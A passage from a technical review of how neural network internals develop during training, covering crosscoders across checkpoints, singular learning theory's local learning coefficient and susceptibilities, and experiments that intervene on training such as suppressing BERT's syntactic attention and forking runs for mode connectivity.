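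From all this, Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining has two phases, a statistical learning phase and then a feature learning phase. In the first, the model's predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs, and its loss came close to the lowest that such frequencies allow. This agrees with the n-gram results of Belrose and colleagues. For the second phase, the evidence is how much room the features occupy:

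D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where w_i is feature i's decoder vector and ŵ_i is the same vector with length 1. Two perpendicular features have a D of 1 each and fill two dimensions, while two identical ones have a D of one half each and fill one. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, and ended at about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. The n-gram evidence is solid as a description of what the model predicts early on. It is weaker evidence that few new features form in that phase, since a sparse dictionary could miss representations that are not sparse.

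To connect features to behaviour, Ge and colleagues scored each feature's contribution to a task much as Hanna and colleagues scored edges, using clean and corrupted inputs and an averaged gradient. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in training. Features that mark the phrase "near the desk" and its end appeared later, and three of these were the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of features ruined performance on subject-verb agreement, and keeping only those features restored it. On the John and Mary task, removing the top features severely reduced performance, but keeping only them did not restore it, so the crosscoder had found features that the model needs for that task, but not enough of them to perform it.

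### Grammar in pairs and triplets of checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters, and chose checkpoints where accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the similarity of activations changed. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at the first checkpoint to over 90% at the third.

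Decoder norms cover every feature, whether or not it matters for grammar. Bayazit and colleagues instead estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), the change in the model's preference for the right verb when the feature is set to zero. They then divided it among the checkpoints:

RelIE for checkpoint c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

If removing a feature shifts the preference by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at three checkpoints, its relative indirect effects are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The measure ignores the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another can look like one that the model kept.

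Some of the features in Pythia had these values:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for word fragments became less important and detectors for grammatical categories became more important, even after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the important features at 286 billion tokens had already mattered at 4 billion. A few, like the one for "woman", mattered early and late but much less in between. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss this dip, and comparing only the first two would suggest that the feature was vanishing.

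During BLOOM's training, detectors that worked in several languages replaced some that worked in only one. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a main-verb detector for English only. The overlap between the top features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose clearly by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less, and much of Hindi's overlap with other languages was in punctuation features.

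These crosscoders lost some information. When Bayazit and colleagues ran Pythia on the reconstructions from its three-checkpoint crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 divides the probability of the right token by about 1.7 on average, so the crosscoder lost the most information about the finished model. They also note that their gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal effect, so they checked them by ablating the top ten features for each task one by one. In Pythia, the ablation results had an average correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with relative decoder norms.

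### Shared features that look new

Researchers have tested crosscoders most thoroughly on a base model and its chat version, which are checkpoints from successive stages of training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which the usual L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the norm, can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

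They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is always active with f = 1, and its true length is 0.35 in the earlier model and 1 in the later one. For a true length s, the crosscoder chooses the decoder norm d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

The norm is d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, it is 0.6 at the later checkpoint and zero at the earlier one, so the feature seems new even though the earlier model already had it at about a third of its final strength.

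The second is latent decoupling. In the rotation example, a crosscoder could represent French with one feature whose decoder norm is 1 at both checkpoints, for a penalty of 2. It could also use two features, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Each has a penalty of 1, so the total is the same and minimizing the loss does not favor the single feature. In the two-feature version, one French feature disappears just as another appears. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in Gemma 2, with one feature apparently exclusive to each model and a cosine similarity of 1 between them.

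To catch both errors, they take a feature that seems exclusive to the later model and find the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The test is the ratio

ν = β_earlier / β_later

which is near 0 for a specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example it is 0.35, so the test would reveal that the earlier model had the feature too. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems occurred. Of 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model, most failed.

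Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. This puts no direct pressure on the norms, and splitting a feature in two would waste one of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed. When the researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, compared with 6% for the other half.

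This matters for both studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty. Their relative indirect effect has the same problem, because removing a feature from the reconstruction has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder vector has shrunk to zero. The ablation check used the same dictionaries, so it could not expose the error either. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions but is still steep for weak ones, so their dictionary could also have missed a faint early version of a feature. However, they trained probes to predict when each feature was active, and the probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms. This is good evidence that norms track how easily a feature can be read from a checkpoint, although the labels came from the crosscoder itself.

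Work from 2026 has not removed the difficulty of telling new features from shared ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features with a low norm in one model are shared, as are many features in the parts of the dictionary that some crosscoders reserve for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) changes the training objective for cases where fine-tuning was narrow, and checks that this does not increase the number of dead features or reduce the variance explained. A crosscoder could pass both checks and still misclassify a shared feature as new.

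BatchTopK also cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Barez and colleagues add that a rotated feature can still be mistaken for a new one, and advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses. They describe a useful control in which researchers update an autoencoder in stages, changing first only the text, then only the model, and finally both. A feature that appears only when both change is more likely to come from training.

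### Dictionary size and apparent lifetimes

The number of features a researcher allows in a dictionary can also affect how long a feature seems to last. Ge and colleagues found three features in their largest dictionary that responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and vanished suddenly, lasting for one continuous period, and the periods did not overlap. The researchers then looked for similar features in dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at any checkpoint, whatever the dictionary's size, but larger dictionaries split the training run among more of these features.

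The small dictionary may have represented a slowly changing pattern of activation as one continuous feature, or the large one may have split a lasting feature into several. Ge and colleagues think that the pattern did change slightly, which would make both descriptions partly right. They saw this splitting only rarely, and mostly in features that are active very often. Since it can happen even to features with plenty of data, a feature's sudden appearance or disappearance in a single dictionary is weak evidence of a transition in the model unless it recurs in dictionaries of other sizes.

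## Measuring the geometry of the loss during training

The programme of Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, based on singular learning theory (SLT), starts from the loss. Researchers change a model's weights slightly, measure how much the loss rises, and track how this response changes over training. Circuit searches, by contrast, need a task, and crosscoders need a chosen dictionary size.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

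Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Classical statistics usually assumes that each setting gives different predictions, which is true when fitting a straight line but not when training a neural network. In the two-layer linear network, for example, a mode has strength 3 whether its strengths in the two layers are 3 and 1 or √3 and √3.

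Around any good solution, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others make no difference. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights there. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. (Some solutions also have a logarithmic factor.) Take a model with a single weight w and its minimum at zero. If the loss is w², it stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

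| Tolerance ε | Width if the loss is w² | Width if the loss is w⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The loss 100w² has a valley ten times narrower than that of w², but both have an LLC of 1/2, so the LLC does not measure steepness. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, their LLCs add, so w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of 3/2 and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. In the linear network, the two weights for a mode together have an LLC of 1/2, because only their product affects the loss.

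A lower local learning coefficient (LLC) means a simpler solution, one in which the data constrain fewer directions in weight space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the measure for individual solutions, with the aim of giving essentially equivalent models the same value. For example, rotating a hidden layer and compensating in the next layer leaves the LLC unchanged, although a probe trained on the original layer can stop working.

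### How a Bayesian learner switches solutions

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every weight setting, depending on how well that setting predicts the n examples seen so far. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum of their region contribute little. A region with minimum loss L therefore gets a probability roughly proportional to e^(−nL) multiplied by its volume at ε = 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

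F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The first term, which contains the loss, grows in proportion to n, and the second, which contains the LLC, grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore be more probable than a more accurate one until there is enough data. For example, a region with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5 is more probable at small n than one with a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 50.

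| Examples | Free energy of the simple region | Free energy of the complex region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 135 | 395 |
| 8,100 | 855 | 855 |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,495 |

Because these values are logarithms, the switch happens over a small range of examples. With 8,000 examples, the simple region is about 83 times as probable as the complex one, and with 8,200 the complex region is about 87 times as probable. The approximation leaves out smaller terms that could move the crossing point.

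SLT calls such a switch a phase transition. In their 2023 agenda, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes reported during training were phase transitions. They expected enough of a network's knowledge, though not all of it, to arise this way that researchers could organise the study of internal structure around transitions. Some critics thought this focus was too narrow, because SLT might help explain why networks generalise even if they don't learn abruptly. Some supporters thought the agenda had understated the importance of transitions, because observers can extrapolate a gradual change but may have no warning of a sudden one.

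### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a transformer, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weight settings near those of a checkpoint, w*. They draw settings with probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and compute

estimated LLC = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

Here nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it is pulled back towards the checkpoint. In the one-weight examples, if we ignore the pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. With nβ = 100, these are 0.005 and 0.0025, and multiplying them by 100 gives the LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4.

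The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights downhill on a batch of data, pulls them towards w* and adds random noise. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues ran 20 sequences of 200 steps at each checkpoint of the main language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. The researchers still got stable estimates when the pull towards w* was strong enough.

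### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues plotted the LLC over the training of two models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Given several pairs of x and y from a hidden linear rule, it had to predict y for a new x. The researchers smoothed each curve, treated the points where it briefly levelled off as boundaries between stages, and looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage.

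| Model | Steps | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow each token |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
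| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | The model learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Many normalisation weights went to zero, and the model got worse on unusually large inputs |

Each model also had a final stage in which they found no significant change.

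They matched each stage to a measurement. For the first language stage, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of adjacent pairs of tokens. The two were closest around the end of the stage, when the gap was only 0.3 nats (the unit of loss that uses natural logarithms). For the second, they removed information about each token's position. This barely changed the loss at first but raised it more and more during that stage, as the model came to rely on word order.

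The stages are good evidence that the LLC responds to real changes, because Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries without using any of these measurements. They found similar boundaries in training runs with other random seeds. In the regression model, simpler statistics based on the curvature of the loss did not show clear boundaries. But Hoogland and colleagues chose the measurements after finding the stages, and the match between the two is only a correlation in time.

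The stages also look less like phase transitions than the agenda might suggest. The second language stage lasted 5,600 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual. Training only adds modes in the linear network, but here the LLC fell during the third language stage and the two late regression stages. In the regression model, the weights going to zero may explain part of the fall, since the output no longer depended on many other weights. The fall in the language model remains unexplained. A simpler solution with the same loss would have a lower free energy, so a fall does not contradict the formula, but there is no full theory of these stages.

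### The LLC of a single attention head

A single LLC for a whole model cannot show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore refined the LLC in two ways. They varied the weights of one attention head while holding all other weights fixed, and they measured the loss on particular kinds of text, such as computer code.

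They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model, with eight heads per layer. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified from attention patterns and ablations. By the end of training, second-layer heads with simple functions, such as continuing repeated text or matching brackets, had low LLCs, while heads that had memorised many common sequences had high ones.

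Two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC when the loss was measured on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They ablated each head and looked at which of the model's predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as the researchers had expected.

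Wang and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams (common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent), and used its output as the text for measuring LLCs in the two-layer model. From about the third stage, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads on this text began to fall, while those in the second layer rose for a time. The fall was surprising because ablations suggested that the first-layer heads were predicting multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that these heads were losing some simple multigrams and starting to pass information to second-layer heads.

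Wang and colleagues tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets. They patched the first-layer multigram heads, replacing their outputs with averages, but only on the route into that head. For nested brackets, patching began to raise the loss at about the point in training that the LLCs had suggested. For brackets that were not nested, it did some damage during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly one head reads from another also rose between the two sets of heads during the fourth stage. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit. Most of the causal evidence for it came from patching, after the LLCs had suggested where and when to look.

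The LLC is a static tool, because calculating it takes only one checkpoint and some data. Its early uses were developmental partly because a single LLC is just one number, while LLCs measured over training form a curve whose shape researchers can interpret. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads as they did without those curves. Hoogland wrote in 2025 that as the tools had improved, researchers no longer always needed this extra information from training.

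### Susceptibilities

The tool that has done most to reduce this dependence is the susceptibility, which estimates how a part of the model would respond to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, imagine replacing a small share h of the training distribution q with text from another distribution q′, such as code:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Let φ be the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ would change as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It equals

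χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the new text, and Cov is the covariance over weight settings sampled near the checkpoint. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the samples already show whether the changes that raise φ also raise L′.

Researchers can replace L′ with the loss on a single token in its context, then subtract the head's average over tokens. A negative result means that changes to the head's weights that damage the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the head works against the token. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression.

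The result is a table with a row for every token and a column for every head, all from one checkpoint. Baker and colleagues analysed this table for the 3-million-parameter language model and found that its main patterns separated induction heads from multigram heads. However, a single pattern accounted for 99% of the variance in the second layer. Susceptibilities also had very little correlation with the effects of ablating heads. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information. They may be right, but it also means that ablations give little direct support for interpreting susceptibilities as expression and suppression.

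Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to the finished 14-million-parameter Pythia model without using its training history. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, removed the pattern common to all of them, and grouped tokens with similar values. This gave 510 clusters, including ones for prepositions, months and seasons, and the closing tags of web pages. Some clusters might reflect little more than token identity, which even a random network preserves. Others are more telling because they depend on context. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, and different variable names were grouped together when they followed a multiplication sign.

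About half the clusters (259) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders, though those autoencoders came from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The clusters from the small model also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that in larger models, sampling may be harder and distances noisier.

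### Training runs and Bayesian learners

A fundamental objection to the programme is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all weight settings and switches between regions as the number of examples grows. A training run follows a single path through the weights, so it can reach only the regions on that path. The 2023 agenda acknowledged that a single run is most like a single particle, and that physicists do not speak of phase transitions in a single particle. But it argued that the shape of the loss causes transitions in both Bayesian learning and training runs.

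The best evidence for this reply comes from a very small network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a model that has to represent six features in two dimensions, and gives exact LLCs for several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss | LLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five corners | 0.069 | 7 |
| A variant of the five corners | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Six corners | 0.048 | 8.5 |

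According to Hoogland and colleagues, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent made rapid transitions between arrangements in such models, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly during these transitions. In the table, the variant has the same LLC as the six corners but a higher loss, so by the free energy formula a Bayesian learner would never prefer it. Gradient descent can still slow down there, though, as it does near the saddle points of the linear network.

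Another reply is to make a weaker claim. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model and uses it only to study the network at that point. This justifies sampling around a checkpoint, however training got there, but not using free energy to predict where training will go next. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the Bayesian process and stages in deep learning is not yet understood. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still presents mathematicians with the question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.

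### Cost and settings

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, a long time for such a small model. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer samples for their additional runs, which took about two hours each on one of Google's TPU chips. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports about one TPU-hour per run for small regression models.

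A more serious problem is that the estimate is sensitive to the settings. It can diverge if the steps are too large, and may not settle in time if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution elsewhere, and the estimate no longer describes the checkpoint. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues test them at several checkpoints. The pull also depends on distances between raw weights, so two equivalent models can get different estimates even though their true LLCs are equal.

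LLC estimates usually can't be checked against a known correct value. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD is not theoretically guaranteed to converge when used this way, and its own exact method covers only models with two parameters. Wang and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the values of their LLCs but have reason to believe that the heads are in the right order.

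*From Global to Local* (2025) compares two samplers for estimating the LLC, ordinary SGLD and a version that adapts the step size for each weight. The adaptive version gave more consistent LLC curves over a wider range of settings. When its steps were far too large, it failed with an obvious numerical error, whereas ordinary SGLD could produce a plausible but wrong number.

### Tests against independently known mechanisms

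Most matches between the LLC and internal structure are retrospective. Researchers already knew that small language models learn pairs of tokens before longer patterns and later form induction heads, so they knew what to look for. The specialised induction head and the multigram circuit are better evidence, because in both cases researchers drew a new hypothesis from the LLC and then supported it with another method. Some theoretical work also makes predictions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, and predicts that they will progress from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones. This is much less specific than predicting when a particular circuit will form.

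Researchers have also applied these tools to much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for use in training. But Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, observe that nobody working at this scale had an independently identified mechanism to check the results against.

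Ji and colleagues used ablation and patching to identify a circuit in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model that chooses the right closing bracket for a sequence. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLPs). When they removed the directions that track open brackets from the components that write them, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of directions of the same size hardly affected it. After identifying the circuit, they measured the loss around every component at all 154 checkpoints.

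On this model, the standard sampler moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this dominated the result. Ji and colleagues therefore used only small movements that left the predictions almost unchanged. In that region, the loss was very nearly quadratic, and at one representative setting the next correction was only 0.03% of the estimate. This weakens the case for SLT, because its main advantage over ordinary curvature is that it can account for directions in which the loss grows like w⁴. The estimated number of constrained directions also kept growing as the sampler became stricter, so the count had no natural cutoff.

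The LLC estimates had a mixed match with the circuit. At the final checkpoint, ablating components with higher LLC estimates tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues compared changes over training using a curvature measure that adds up how strongly the predictions respond to movements in all of a component's weights. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same component. The correlation was still 0.50 when that component's ablation effects were replaced with the median for the whole model. Much of the correlation therefore reflected a trend across the model, and is little evidence of which component was becoming important.

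Counting the constrained directions, which is closer to the idea behind the LLC, gave results more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effects for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can grow stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so its importance rises while the count stays the same.

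The standard sampler's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, a relationship the careful measurements did not show. The sampler may therefore detect something real when it moves away from the checkpoint, but it is not yet clear what.

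## Experiments that change training itself

No matter how closely spaced the checkpoints are, a structure that forms just before an ability appears may not have caused it, because a third change may have produced both.

Researchers can test this more directly by changing training so that the structure doesn't form, or forms earlier, and seeing what happens to the ability.

### Needed now and needed in order to learn

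When researchers ablate part of a finished model, they find out whether the model needs that part now. Whether the model needed it in order to learn is a separate matter, and the two answers can differ:

| | Ablating it at the end does harm | Ablating it at the end does little harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing it during training does harm | The model uses the structure and found no full substitute | The structure helped earlier and may now be a vestige |
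| Preventing it during training does little harm | The model uses the structure but could have learned another way | The structure is a side effect, or other parts can replace it |

If the intervention lasts until the end of training, the final model both lacks the structure and learned without it, so either could explain poor performance. Researchers can separate these two causes by switching the intervention on or off partway through.

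### Neurons that respond to one class

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to a single class, even in early and middle layers. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that ablating these neurons in a trained network reduces its accuracy only slightly, so it was unclear why training produces them.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed such neurons through the training of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A full run lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

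SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5. One that responds equally to every class has an index of 0, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1.

Average selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last layers, which have to distinguish the classes.

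Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. This did more damage early in training than later in two of the three groups of early and middle layers, and the trend was less clear in the third. Ablating neurons in random order did roughly the same damage at every epoch. It also did more damage than ablating the selective ones first, even in the early epochs, so the selective neurons were never especially important to the network's current decisions.

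To find out whether the network needed them in order to learn, the researchers added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers:

loss = classification loss + 20 × average SI

A network trained with this penalty from epoch 0 was much less accurate and had still not caught up after 60 epochs. A network penalised only from epoch 5, after the peak, did almost as well as one with no penalty. Starting the penalty at any epoch from 1 to 4 also did little harm, so only the first epoch was critical.

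Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a trained network are left over from a brief period when they were useful. They suggest that early in training a network behaves almost like a linear one, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together, and the later layers reuse what the early ones have learned. Consistent with this, the representations in early and late layers were most alike during the first few epochs.

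Ablating these neurons in the finished network had already shown that it could largely do without them, and the training study suggests why they exist. But the evidence that the network needed them early in training is weaker than the evidence that they are left over from that period. When the researchers lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20, so it could learn well without the early peak. A penalty one twentieth as strong made little difference. The strong penalty also made the network predict a few classes too often in the early epochs, which may account for some of the harm.

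### Syntactic attention in BERT

Some of BERT's attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this syntactic attention structure and ask whether BERT needs it to learn grammar. There was reason to doubt that it does, because among the 25 MultiBERTs, models with more of this structure were no better at grammar or at predicting hidden words.

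The researchers trained BERT-Base with three seeds and measured syntactic attention, or how often attention picked out a word's true grammatical partner. To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and counted the model as correct if it gave the first a higher probability. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply shortly afterwards. The order was the same for all three seeds, and the jumps remained when the researchers replaced both accuracy scores with continuous ones.

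To test whether the attention structure caused the improvement in grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ suppresses the structure, and a negative λ encourages it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar |
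| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanent suppression raised the loss and weakened the model's grammar, though its grammar score stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. Encouraging the structure preserved grammar but raised the loss even more, which suggests that syntactic attention competes with another strategy the model could learn. In the suppressed model, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual. The model was then improving fastest at predictions that use long stretches of context, so the competing strategy probably relies on distant words.

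The researchers therefore tried suppressing syntactic attention only at the start of training. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more strongly, and gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the benefit was gone by 300,000 steps. Much longer suppression prevented the structure's usual jump altogether. The worst time to end the suppression was around step 6,000, while the model was learning the other strategy.

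Permanently suppressing the structure doesn't show whether the model needs it now or needed it in order to learn, because the final model also lacks it. The timing is better evidence, since grammar still improved only after the structure had appeared when Chen and colleagues delayed or advanced it. The experiment also helps explain why comparing the 25 MultiBERTs was uninformative. If all of them have the structure, small differences in its strength reveal little about what would happen without it.

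It is less clear that the penalty removed syntax specifically. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed model paid less attention to nearby words in general, so its grammar might have suffered because it lost local context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured. Penalising attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help separate the effect of losing syntax from that of losing local context. The grammar scores are also uncertain, with standard errors of about five percentage points for the ordinary and suppressed models at 300,000 steps.

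Researchers can also intervene on a structure without adding a penalty. In work on induction heads, they have changed the architecture and held activations fixed during training.

### Forked runs

In a forked run, researchers copy a checkpoint, continue training the copies with one difference between them, and compare the results. They don't have to guess which structure matters.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out when chance stops affecting the outcome of training. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture:

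barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2

where α runs from 0 to 1, tracing a straight line between the two networks. If the copies have errors of 8% and 10% and the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the barrier is 51 percentage points. If there is almost no barrier, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that they lie in the same low region of the loss. Frankle and colleagues accepted barriers below two points.

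| Network | Point after which forks stayed connected |
| --- | --- |
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | The random starting weights |
| VGG-16 (small photographs) | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, the worst mixtures of copies forked at the very start of training did no better than guessing. Copies forked later had less time to separate, which could explain why they separated less. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of two networks for a full-length run after the fork, with the learning rate reset, and the barriers were the same as before.

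They also applied this result to a method for thinning networks, which removes most of a network's smallest weights, returns the rest to their values from an earlier step and trains the network again. Networks thinned this much reached full accuracy only if they were already stable in the forking test.

Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. In the two-layer linear network, a mode has strength 3 whether its strengths in the two layers are both √3 or both −√3. These two solutions compute the same function, but halfway between them both strengths are zero and the network outputs zero. Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can also have a barrier between them, and reordering the neurons to match removes it.

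### Barriers and different mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for such symmetries, the networks use different mechanisms. They define a network's mechanism by the changes to the input that do not affect the network. For example, changing the background does not affect a network that recognises birds by their shape, but it does affect one that relies on the sky.

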